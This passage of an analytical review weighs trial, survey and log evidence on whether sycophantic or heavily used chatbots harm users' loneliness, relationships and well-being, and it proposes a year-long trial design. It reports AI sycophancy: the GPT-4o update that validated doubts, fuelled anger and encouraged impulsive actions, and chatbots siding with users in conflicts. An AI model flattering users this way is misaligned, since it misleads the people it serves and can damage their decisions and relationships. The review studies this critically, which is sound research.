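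Comparisons within each trial are based on random assignment. The AI's warmth affected how often people said goodbye to it after a month, but had no detectable effect after one session. Even after a month, people did not say goodbye significantly more often to the warm versions overall than to the cold ones, because they also said goodbye unusually often to the coldest version. At that setting, 15.8% felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5% at the others. A goodbye is better evidence than a rating of attachment, but it does not measure affection alone.

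The second trial also shows how easily the number of sessions can be confounded with the time since last use. After four weeks of use, relationship-seeking AI had raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by 5.8 points out of 100. In the single-session trial, the corresponding effect was 1.3 points and not significant. But the researchers asked the four-week group on the last day of use and the single-session group about a month after their only chat. A single session may have had no effect, or an effect that faded before the researchers asked. The effect of four weeks' use might also have faded, but the researchers did not measure it again later.

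Single sessions can therefore overstate some effects and miss others. The quarrel experiments found that people were keener to return to a sycophantic AI after one chat, but effects on judgements of appeal like this one shrank most over the month. Kirk and colleagues could detect growing attachment only because they asked the same people week after week. Neither kind of study found much effect on well-being. Relationship-seeking made no discernible difference to people's emotional or social health after four weeks, and Luettgau and colleagues found that the small differences after one chat disappeared within weeks.

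Applying these results directly to sycophancy is risky because Kirk and colleagues varied relationship-seeking, and an AI can claim to have feelings without agreeing with anything the user says. But in this model, increasing relationship-seeking from λ = −1.5 to λ = 1.5, a wider range than in the trials, also raised its score on a sycophancy benchmark from 36.9% to 88.6%. Participants may have responded partly to agreement, but the trial cannot show how much.

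Kirk and colleagues also found that appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of warmth (λ = 0.5) and were lower at λ = 1. If sycophancy works the same way, an experiment that compares an extremely flattering AI with a neutral one could miss the level that people find most attractive. That would fit Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people enjoyed the more sycophantic AI slightly less than the ordinary one.

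### Five days with a personalised AI

The newest repeated-use trial, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, September 2026), tested whether an AI that knows more about its users affects them differently over time. In the study, 992 people discussed their relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI had no personal information, a second group's had summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third group's had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire.

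As the days went by, people in all three groups felt closer to the AI and rated it more competent and useful. Personalisation made no significant difference to any of these trends. Kirk and colleagues also found that memory mostly had no effect, so a laboratory chatbot's lack of memory may be a less serious flaw than it seems.

After the first session, people with a personalised AI were less inclined to take its advice than people with the ordinary one (d = −0.35 with memory and −0.41 with the questionnaire). The questionnaire group then caught up faster, and the estimated daily changes imply that about half of its initial gap had closed by the fifth session. A one-day study would therefore have overstated how much personalisation reduces people's willingness to take advice. It might also have led readers to attribute the memory group's gap to memory, although the AI had nothing to remember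 on the first day. Akbulut and colleagues note that the different instructions in that AI's system prompt may explain the gap.

They attribute the changes that all groups shared to repeated exposure. That is reasonable for closeness to the AI, which people could hardly have developed without using it. The explanation is weaker for the drop in how comfortable people felt asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, which appeared in the memory group and the group with no personalisation. Every participant used an AI, so the trial had no group that spent the same five days thinking about difficult relationships without one. Being asked every day about boundaries and strained friendships might make anyone warier of asking a friend for help. The final sample also included only people who completed all five sessions, and about 10% of those who started dropped out.

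The trial did not vary sycophancy. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that sycophancy and an AI's knowledge of its user could reinforce each other, because an AI that knows a user's view of the world can more easily agree with it. None of the repeated-use trials described here varied both, so the long-term effect of a sycophantic chatbot that remembers its user is still untested.

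## Evidence from people's ordinary use of AI

In the repeated-use trials, researchers usually chose the AI, the schedule and the topics. Other studies come closer to daily life by letting people use their own chatbots or by examining past conversations. However, researchers in these studies do not control what the AI says, which makes it much harder to link any effect to sycophancy in particular.

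### Asking people to confide in a chatbot

The largest trial of this kind took place in France. For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), a survey company recruited adults from its online panel and randomly assigned half of them to have a short conversation about their personal lives with an AI of their choice at least once a day for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts the sample at 12,365 people.

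By the end of the month, the chat group was lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life than the control group, and ate more dinners alone. Yet the chat group found their AI conversations pleasant, and rated them higher on average than the control group did. In this trial at least, enjoyment of the conversations was a poor indicator of their effects.

The abstract calls the effects "consistently adverse", which describes their direction but not their size. In a trial this large, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. According to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), a final sample of 8,000 would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. With an effect that small, a random person from the higher-scoring group would outscore a random person from the other group about 52 times in 100.

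Nobody checked whether people had the conversations they were asked to have. According to the trial's *Questionnaire*, both groups were to note each day whether they had discussed something personal with an AI, and report the total at the end. The bonus did not depend on the total, so people gained nothing by exaggerating, but some may have guessed or rounded up. Fréget and colleagues report that the request substantially increased social and emotional use of AI. Their main analysis compares people by assigned group, which is the right choice because people who keep up a daily task for a month differ from people who give up. This analysis measures the effect of the request, which may be smaller than the effect of the conversations if many people ignored the request.

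Dropout could be a more serious problem. The analysis plan *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026) assumes that 20% of participants will not finish. People with busy social lives may be quicker to give up a daily chat with an AI. If enough of them left, the remaining chat group would look lonelier even if the chats had no effect.

In a pilot with 1,000 people, the researchers found no difference in dropout between the groups. For the full trial, they planned to check the effect of uneven dropout with a method called Lee bounds. If a larger share of one group finishes, researchers remove the surplus from that group and calculate the result twice, once without its highest scorers and once without its lowest. The two results show the most that uneven dropout could have changed the outcome in either direction. If 80% of one group and 78% of the other finished, and scores followed a bell curve,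 the gap could shift the result by up to 0.06 standard deviations, which is as large as the effect the researchers designed the trial to detect.

The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. In the first survey, people rated their satisfaction and loneliness before answering anything about AI, but in the second survey the AI questions came first. Someone who has just reported confiding in a chatbot on 26 days may then report feeling lonelier. Both groups saw the same order, but it may have affected the chat group more because they had more chatbot use to report. The number of dinners eaten alone is firmer evidence than the loneliness ratings because it is less sensitive to question order.

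Finally, the control group had no comparable daily task. Putting their worries into words for a month might lower people's mood even if they did it in a journal, and the analysis plan lists rumination as one possible mechanism. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a smaller trial that included a journal group. Each day for two weeks, 296 first-year students texted another student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot helped no more than the journal.

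### Taking AI away

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid regular users to stop using AI assistants. Between May and July 2026, they recruited, through Prolific, 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices.

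Loneliness fell 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). People in the two-week group also reported more social support and more frequent in-person contact, and the gap in daily social contacts widened over the two weeks. But their mood and broader well-being did not improve significantly. Dolan (2026) points out in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* that the researchers had planned their sample to detect effects of at least 0.30, three times the difference they found in loneliness.

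The one-day break was partly meant to make the study's purpose harder to guess, but anyone paid to give up AI for two weeks may still suspect that the researchers hope to see an improvement. The lack of any clear change in mood is some evidence against the idea that this suspicion explains the results, since people trying to please the researchers would probably have reported feeling better too.

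Among people who completed the final survey of the two-week period, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group kept to their break.

Dropout is more worrying because it was uneven. About 86% of the two-week group completed that survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Pay may explain the gap, since participants earned $80 for a successful two-week break and $5.71 for a one-day break. By the logic of Lee bounds, dropout this uneven could shift the difference in final loneliness scores by up to 0.25 standard deviations in either direction, so a measured reduction of 0.10 could reflect a true effect anywhere from a reduction of 0.35 to an increase of 0.15.

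That range is probably too pessimistic. The main analysis measures each person's change from their own starting point, which varies less than loneliness itself, and it includes surveys that dropouts answered before leaving. Zhao and colleagues also gave more weight to participants who resembled the dropouts, and found an effect of similar size. But this adjustment only corrects for differences the researchers measured. If people in the one-day group left because their social lives had improved, for example, the study would overstate the benefit of a longer break.

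### What the follow-up shows about lasting harm

Two weeks after the break ended, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 442 participants again. The two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.016). The larger estimate is not evidence that the benefit grew, because it comes from fewer people and a different statistical model. The 95% intervals implied by the p-values also overlap substantially, running from about 0.01 to 0.19 during the break and from about 0.03 to 0.30 at the follow-up.

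People in the two-week group also said they were still using AI less than people in the one-day group did. Among the 326 who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. The lasting difference in loneliness could therefore come from the original break or from a smaller reduction in use that continued afterward.

The treatment in this trial was the removal of AI, so persistence at follow-up means that the benefit of the break outlasted the break. It is not evidence that AI does lasting harm. If AI had caused loneliness that continued long after people stopped using it, a two-week break would have made little difference. The trial can detect only harm that begins to ease within weeks of stopping. If its main result is right, some of the loneliness connected with AI use is reversible.

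### Why neither trial isolates sycophancy

Both trials changed how much people used AI, and sycophancy is only one part of that use. People also spend time on it, get information from it, put effort into describing their problems and miss out on conversations with other people. Sycophancy could account for all of the effect or none of it. It could even work in the opposite direction, if flattery cheers people up a little while the time spent alone makes them lonelier.

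Sycophancy is not an obvious explanation for the result in the American trial. Most participants (84.4%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations that the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues think AI displaces human contact by answering questions that people would otherwise ask each other. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues during the break. A chatbot that doesn't flatter its users can also supply a recipe, so it could displace the same contact.

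Sycophancy is a more plausible explanation in the French trial, where people discussed their personal lives with an AI every day. Fréget and colleagues wrote in their plan that an AI might side with users in conflicts and reinforce their grievances. After the trial, Fréget told Osmonbekov that he could imagine this making someone slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody. This is a hypothesis, and the trial did not randomise how much the AI agreed with people.

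The questionnaire asked people who had discussed a conflict with an AI to rate whose side it had taken, from 0 (entirely the other people's) to 10 (entirely the respondent's). If those who gave high ratings were also the loneliest, the chatbot's support might have isolated them, but they might also have been in worse conflicts or have told the story in a way that invited agreement. Answers from the first survey would be safer to use than those from the last, because the month of chats could not have affected them. They would still come from people who differ in many ways besides how their AI behaves.

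The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, which did assign the AI's behaviour, gives a reason to doubt that sycophancy explains why people saw less of each other. There, sycophancy lowered people's satisfaction with their social lives but not the time they spent with others, whereas the French and American trials both found changes in contact itself. Displacement would explain that pattern more naturally, but the trials differed in too many ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

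### When people choose their own dose

Many studies compare people who use AI a lot with people who use it a little. But people choose how much they use it, and whatever led someone to use it heavily may also explain how they are doing. This problem can arise even in a randomised trial, if researchers randomise the type of AI but let participants decide how long to use it.

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants could use ChatGPT for longer than five minutes, and some used it for less. Their average daily use ranged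 from about one minute to almost 28 minutes.

People who used the chatbot for longer were lonelier at the end of the month, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the AI. But the researchers did not randomise how long people used the chatbot, and the later version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, found no main effects of the conditions they did randomise.

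One explanation is reverse causation, in which loneliness leads people to use a chatbot more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps but can't account for what happened during the month. Suppose 100 people all start with a loneliness score of 2.2 on the study's 1-to-4 scale, and the chatbot affects none of them. In the second week, 20 go through a break-up. They begin talking to the chatbot for ten minutes a day and finish at 2.8, while the other 80 talk for five minutes a day and stay at 2.2. The heavier users end up 0.6 points lonelier, and adjusting for the starting scores changes nothing because those scores were equal.

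When participants choose how long to use a chatbot, adjusting for that time can also distort comparisons between randomised groups. The first version of the paper made this adjustment and reported that people with a voice chatbot were slightly less lonely than people who typed. But the type of chatbot affected time spent, which averaged 6.2 minutes a day for the engaging voice and 4.4 for text. If typing to a chatbot is dull, the people who do it for ten minutes may be unusually lonely, while all sorts of people may spend ten minutes with an entertaining voice. Text would then look worse among ten-minute users, even if neither version affected loneliness. Comparing the groups as assigned, without adjusting for time, avoids this problem.

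The study also had no comparison group that didn't use AI. Loneliness decreased slightly across the conditions over the month, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the decrease.

Researchers who follow people for longer can at least look at which change tends to come first. In simplified form, a panel study estimates two equations:

later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier AI use

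later AI use = c × earlier AI use + d × earlier loneliness

If AI use makes people lonelier, b should be positive, and if loneliness leads people to AI, d should be positive. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) tested both directions over 12 months among more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries.

Folk and Dunn found that increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. They call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

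Showing that chatbot use came before loneliness would not prove that it caused the loneliness. Someone who moves to a new city may start asking a chatbot about everything in the first week and only notice months later how much they miss their friends. The move would have caused both. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed 439 users twice, links heavier use to lower well-being through less in-person contact. But the users chose how much to use their chatbots, so some other factor could similarly explain both the heavier use and the lower well-being.

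The American deactivation trial provides an indirect test of whether heavy use causes harm. If it does, people who used AI for longer each day should have gained more from giving it up. Zhao and colleagues found no sign of this (p = 0.965), although people who had had their accounts for longer did gain more. The test is weak because participants estimated their own daily use and none of them were very light users. Still, the result is a reason to suspect that much of the difference between heavy and light users comes from the kinds of people they are rather than how much they use AI.

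### What conversation logs can count

Companies that run chatbots can see what the AI said, which the researchers in the trials above could not. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The conversations came from one week in December 2025, according to The Decoder. The study looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the conversation would lead someone to see reality less accurately, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values.

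The rates for reality and action come from BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, and the rate for value judgements comes from an unofficial summary, *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*. The last column of the table is calculated from these rates.

| Severe risk of | Rate | Approximate number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| A distorted view of reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1,150 |
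| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 710 |
| Distorted action | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |

Rates were much higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Anthropic says the AI's influence on these matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

A conversation can qualify without sycophancy, so the rates do not measure harmful sycophancy specifically. A chatbot could distort a user's view of reality through sycophancy, for example by agreeing that the user's sister is manipulative after hearing only one side. It could also do so by being wrong about something on which the user had no opinion.

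Nobody could read 1.5 million conversations, so the researchers relied on automated classification. When the thing a classifier looks for is rare, even a very accurate one can produce mostly false alarms:

share flagged = r × share of real cases caught + (1 − r) × share of harmless cases flagged

If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, it would produce about 750 false alarms in 1.5 million conversations, or roughly two thirds of the 1,150 flagged for reality distortion. If it missed many real cases, the figure would instead be too low. Checking a sample of flagged conversations by hand would reveal the false alarms, but estimating how many cases the classifier missed would require a much larger sample of unflagged ones.

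The rates are also per conversation, not per person. If every conversation carried the same 1 in 1,300 risk, someone who had ten conversations a week would have about a 33% chance of at least one severe case in a year. If most cases came from a small number of people in crisis, their chance would be far higher and the typical user's far lower.

The most serious gap in the logs is what people do after the conversation ends. A user may return to say that they sent the angry message the chatbot helped them write, but most of what people do next is not recorded. They may have ignored the advice, or may already have been about to cut off their sister before they opened the app. This is why the researchers use the word "potential". Logs can show how often ordinary users encounter the kind of response that the experiments test, and in what sort of conversation, but not how much those responses change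 people's lives.

Users' ratings do not supply the missing evidence. The Decoder reports that users at first rated the affected conversations positively. People in the French trial likewise enjoyed the chats that seem to have left them lonelier.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI in effect tested a more sycophantic chatbot on its own users when it released an update to GPT-4o. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version was noticeably more eager to please, to the point of validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

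Before releasing the update, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, the standard way for a company to compare a new version of a product with the current one. Such a test avoids several of the limits of the laboratory studies because people use the product for their own reasons, they don't have to imagine a quarrel, and the test compares the update with the model they would otherwise have used.

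OpenAI measured only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The new version looked good on these measures. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because users seemed to like it. The company's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy.

None of the three measures could have revealed harm. If a flattering chatbot makes someone less likely to apologise to their sister, they may well give it a thumbs-up and come back the next day. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It has since promised sycophancy evaluations and better A/B tests, but its list of improvements does not include measuring users' relationships,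 mood or decisions.

The full release could also have served as a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes people's exposure for reasons unrelated to them. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the problem, then on Monday began a full withdrawal that took about 24 hours. Users did not choose when their chatbot became more flattering or when the change was reversed, so people choosing their own level of exposure is less of a problem than in a comparison of heavy and light users.

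Researchers could have compared ChatGPT users with people who used a different chatbot:

(ChatGPT users during the update − before it) − (other users during the update − before it)

This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

The main practical obstacle was that most users had the new version for only a few days. Researchers would have needed to be surveying people about their moods and quarrels already, as Zhao and colleagues later did daily. Any effect of such brief exposure would probably be tiny. A study needs about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. That is a huge sample for a university but not for OpenAI, which had 500 million weekly users at the time.

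Even with those numbers, the comparison would not have fully isolated sycophancy, because the update also included changes to memory and to how recent the model's information was. The days after the withdrawal would be harder to interpret than the days before it, because OpenAI had by then publicly described the update as sycophantic. Users who read the news might have reconsidered the chatbot's advice for that reason alone.

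## Designing a study that could establish lasting harm

OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 had real users, a real product and two versions that differed in sycophancy. To establish lasting harm, researchers would also need outcomes that reflect people's lives, months of exposure, and measurements taken after the exposure ends. None of the studies described so far combined all of these.

### The proposed trial

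The researchers would recruit adults who already use one general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT. They would randomly assign each account to the ordinary version or a less sycophantic one for at least six months, and ideally twelve. Participants would use the assistant whenever and for whatever they liked. Only one person per household could join, because a chatbot that persuades someone to apologise may also change how their partner behaves.

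The less sycophantic version would not take the user's side without good reason, but would otherwise be as accurate, warm and detailed as the ordinary one. A blunt instruction is unlikely to achieve this. People found the accuracy-first AI built by Naveed and Fain less respectful than the ordinary one, so researchers using a version like that might measure the effects of a year of rudeness instead of reduced sycophancy.

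The company could do better because it can retrain its model or steer the model's internal activations, as Kirk and colleagues did with an open model. Before their trials, they tested the steered versions with 297 people to check that relationship-seeking changed while the replies stayed coherent. A similar test could use *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire that separates uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. In one comparison, people rated a high-sycophancy chatbot far above a low-sycophancy one on uncritical agreement (d = 2.17) and somewhat above it on excitement (d = 0.46). The trial's designers would want a large gap in uncritical agreement and almost none in excitement.

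Some differences between the AI versions should remain. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their sycophantic AI gave less prosocial and more self-focused advice than their other versions. Worse advice may be one way sycophancy does harm, so equalising it would remove part of what the trial is meant to test.

At the end of the twelve months, everyone would get the less sycophantic version for at least three more months. This would end the ordinary group's exposure, so a remaining difference between the groups would be evidence of lasting harm. If everyone went back to the ordinary version instead, a remaining difference would show only that the benefits of a break from sycophancy outlast the break. The researchers would need to check that the two groups' assistants behave alike after the switch, because stored memories of earlier chats might carry over. OpenAI has said that memory sometimes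 worsens the effects of sycophancy, though it had no evidence that memory broadly increases it.

| When | From participants | From other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Before assignment | Quarrels, social contact, loneliness, mental health, use of other chatbots | A partner's or friend's rating of the relationship; past usage |
| During the twelve months | A short monthly survey; a week of daily questions every three months | Usage; automated sycophancy scores for a sample of chats; the partner's or friend's rating every six months |
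| Three months or more after the switch | Everything in the first survey | The partner's or friend's rating; health records, if participants allow it |

The trial would miss any permanent harm that happened before it began. If three years of flattery have already ended someone's closest friendship, a less sycophantic chatbot won't restore it, and both groups will contain people like this. Recruiting new users would help, but Zhao and colleagues point out that people who don't yet use AI are becoming harder to find.

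### What would count as harm

The researchers should define harm before anyone joins. Otherwise they could measure thirty things and call whichever one got worse a harm.

A good main outcome would be how a partner, relative or close friend rates their relationship with the participant three months after the switch. Each participant would name this informant before assignment, and the informant would not know which version the participant had. The study would use informants because sycophancy may distort participants' own reports. For example, someone whose chatbot has sided with them all year may sincerely believe they have behaved well and their sister has become unreasonable.

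Informants have their own interests, though. A controlling husband might rate his wife poorly because she has begun to stand up to him. Participants should therefore choose their informant privately, and the researchers should ask for a second one outside the household. If the relationship gets worse but the participant's own well-being improves, the researchers should report a change, not a harm. Requiring an informant would also exclude some of the loneliest users, who may depend most on a chatbot. The researchers could enrol these users in a parallel group and rely on the users' own reports and records.

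The supporting outcomes should measure behaviour as directly as possible. Each month, participants would list any quarrels and say whether anyone had apologised, and informants would do the same for quarrels they were involved in. The researchers should count unrepaired quarrels per person, including people who had none. Comparing the share of quarrels that ended in an apology would be less reliable, because the chatbot might affect how often people quarrel. If the less sycophantic version prevented the minor arguments that are easiest to mend, a smaller share of its users' quarrels would end in an apology even though those users were better off.

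For severe events, such as psychiatric admissions, clinicians who did not know the assignments would decide which cases qualified.

For any outcome that a person either has or doesn't have, the researchers could report the number needed to harm:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk in one group − risk in the other)

Kirk and colleagues calculated that one additional person would show signs of dependency for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one. This figure is easier to understand than Cohen's d, but it depends on how researchers define a case. They defined dependency as a pattern in people's ratings, in which a person came to want the AI more while liking it less. A person could show this pattern without being any worse off.

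### How many people the trial needs

For a comparison of two averages, the usual formula is

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d.

| d | People per group | How often a random person from the higher group scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 56 times in 100 |
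| 0.1 | 1,570 | 53 times in 100 |
| 0.05 | about 6,300 | 51 times in 100 |

Halving the effect a study must detect quadruples the sample it needs. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found effects of about 0.2, but it used topics where flattery could be harmful. An effect of 0.1 is more plausible for a year of ordinary use. If half of that effect remained three months after the switch, the follow-up would have to detect an effect of 0.05.

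The trial should therefore plan for about 6,300 people with complete data in each group. If 20% drop out, it would need to enroll about 7,900 per group, or nearly 16,000 in all. That is a lot for a university study but fewer than two in every 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

Adjusting for people's starting scores would reduce the number of people needed. If ratings before and after the trial had a correlation of 0.6, the adjustment would remove 36% of the variance, and about 4,000 people per group would be enough. It is safer to treat this reduction as a margin for error, as Fréget, Reshef and Senik did in their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) for the French loneliness trial.

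With 6,300 people per group, finding no difference would also be informative. The 95% interval would run from about −0.035 to 0.035, ruling out all but very small average effects on that outcome.

Rare events need far more people. Suppose that a severe event happens to 1 in 1,000 people with the less sycophantic version and 2 in 1,000 with the ordinary one. Then

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) / (0.002 − 0.001)² ≈ 23,500

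Even then, the comparison would rest on about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. With 7,900 people per group, the chance of detecting this doubling would be only a little over one in three. Researchers should still record severe events in a trial designed around relationships, but they shouldn't present the lack of a significant difference as evidence of safety.

### Encouraging people to switch

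If a company refuses to assign versions, or researchers want to work without its help, the researchers could use an encouragement design. They would randomly invite some users to turn on a less agreeable setting, or to paste in instructions with the same effect, and leave the others alone. Some people will ignore the invitation, and some uninvited users will have changed their settings anyway. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 8% of the user discussions it examined were about custom prompts or instructions to reduce sycophancy.

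Comparing everyone who received an invitation with everyone who didn't gives the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being invited. To estimate the effect of switching, the researchers divide by the difference in uptake:

effect on people who respond = intention-to-treat effect / (uptake if invited − uptake if not invited)

Suppose 40% of invited people use the setting, compared with 10% of uninvited people, so the invitation has changed what 30% of people do. If switching improves relationships by 0.1 standard deviations among that 30%, and the invitation does nothing for anyone else, the average improvement in the whole invited group is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 standard deviations. Dividing 0.03 by 0.3 recovers the 0.1 improvement among the people who switched because of the invitation.

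The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The researchers issue invitations at random, and the invitations change uptake.
- An invitation affects people only by getting them to switch.
- Nobody avoids the setting because of the invitation when they would otherwise have used it.
- One person's invitation does not affect another person's outcome.

The most doubtful assumption is that invitations affect people only by getting them to switch. People who read in an invitation that chatbots often flatter their users might become sceptical of the chatbot's praise even if they never touch the setting. Dividing by uptake would then attribute the warning's effect to the setting. Researchers could give both groups the same information about flattery and vary only how easy it is to switch, for example by offering one group a single button.

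People may also turn the setting on for a week and then turn it off. If the researchers count only people who kept it on for six months as having used it, but a few weeks of use also had some effect, the formula will exaggerate the benefit of six months.

Even if every assumption holds, the estimate applies only to people who switched because of the invitation. Users who most enjoy being agreed with may be the least likely to accept, so the estimate might not apply to them.

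The main drawback is the sample size. Detecting an effect of 0.03 takes 15.7 / 0.03², or about 17,400 people per group. If the company assigned the versions and everyone used the one they got, the effect to detect would be the full 0.1, which takes only 1,570 people per group.

### People who leave the study

Some people may stop using the less sycophantic version. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a participant took a mistaken theory about a machine-learning problem to a low-sycophancy chatbot, which disagreed. The participant kept the theory and rated the chatbot as unreliable. A user who reacts like this may stop answering surveys too.

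The Lee bounds described earlier can show how far uneven dropout might distort the result. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 people to each version, and 800 finish with the ordinary version but only 760 with the less sycophantic one. Among those who finish, relationships are 0.05 standard deviations better in the less sycophantic group.

The extra 40 people in the ordinary group are those who would have left if they had received the other version. The researchers can't identify them, so they calculate the result without the 40 lowest scorers and again without the 40 highest. If scores follow a bell curve, removing 5% from one end moves the group's average by about 0.11 standard deviations:

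lowest 40 removed: 0.05 − 0.11 = −0.06

highest 40 removed: 0.05 + 0.11 = 0.16

The less sycophantic version might therefore have made relationships slightly worse or improved them by three times the estimate from the simple comparison. For the lower bound to stay above zero, completion rates could differ by at most about 1.6 percentage points (80% and 78.4%, for example), and allowing for chance would reduce that limit further.

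The method assumes that the less sycophantic version can make people more likely to leave the study, but never less likely. If it drove away people who hate criticism but kept people who hate flattery, the two groups could have similar completion rates yet contain quite different people. The bounds also describe only people who would finish the study with either version.

Zhao et al. and Ibrahim et al. instead used everyone's partial answers, but that would not correct for someone who dropped out after an argument in November that no survey had recorded.

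Preventing dropout is better than adjusting for it. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 89% of participants finished, but keeping people for fifteen months is much harder. Payment should be the same in both groups. People who stop using the assistant should stay in the study, since they may still be willing to answer surveys. Informants and health records can supply outcomes for people who no longer respond. The researchers could also pick a few hundred dropouts at random and try hard to reach them by phone. If nearly all of them answered, their results could represent those of the other dropouts.

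### Updates, other chatbots and time spent

Commercial models don't stay the same for a year. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. When the company replaced ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, it let paying users keep the old one for only three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

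During the trial, the company could update both versions together, producing a less sycophantic counterpart of each new model. The trial would then test a policy of reducing sycophancy across several models. This would be better than freezing both versions, because the results would then describe an outdated product and participants would miss a year of improvements. After each update, the researchers would give both versions the same test conversations to check that they still differed. If the gap in sycophancy halved for half the year, the average gap would be 75% of the planned one. Assuming the effect shrank in proportion, the trial would need about 78% more people.

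Participants can also use other assistants. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* describes users who compared models and often moved to competing ones. A participant who dislikes the less sycophantic version might keep using it for spreadsheets but discuss quarrels with a more flattering assistant. If 40% of the personal conversations in the less sycophantic group moved to assistants as sycophantic as the ordinary version, an effect of 0.1 might fall to 0.06, and detecting it would require about 4,400 people per group instead of 1,570. The researchers should ask about other assistants every month, and could offer an optional browser extension that records visits to them. They should not exclude people who switch, because the assigned version may have caused the switch.

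The version of the chatbot people are given may also change how much they use AI. Suppose users of the less sycophantic version spend half as long chatting and see their friends more. The trial would correctly show that changing the product helped them, but the cause might be the time they saved rather than anything the chatbot said. In the study by Naveed and Fain, people exchanged about as many messages with the accuracy-first AI (3.57 per discussion) as with the ordinary one (3.38), but they were completing a paid task and had no rival chatbot to turn to.

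Adjusting the results afterwards for time spent would introduce the kind of bias seen in the MIT and OpenAI study. Instead, the researchers could randomise a second feature, such as a daily reminder to take a break, independently of the version. Each version would then have a group with reminders and a group without. Comparing these groups would show the effect of reduced use by itself, provided the reminders reduced use. The main comparison between versions would need no extra participants, but testing whether reminders worked differently in the two versions would take about four times as many participants as detecting a main effect of the same size.

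The trial would also produce many results, and some would be significant by chance. If the researchers wanted to test ten outcomes and keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, the simplest correction would require p < 0.005 for each outcome and about 70% more people. Fréget and colleagues planned a method that needs fewer extra people, the Romano–Wolf procedure, which repeatedly resamples the data to account for how closely the outcomes are related. They applied it separately to subjective well-being, relationships and social contact. The proposed trial could avoid most of the problem by having a single main outcome and reporting the other results as supporting or exploratory evidence.

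### Cheaper designs

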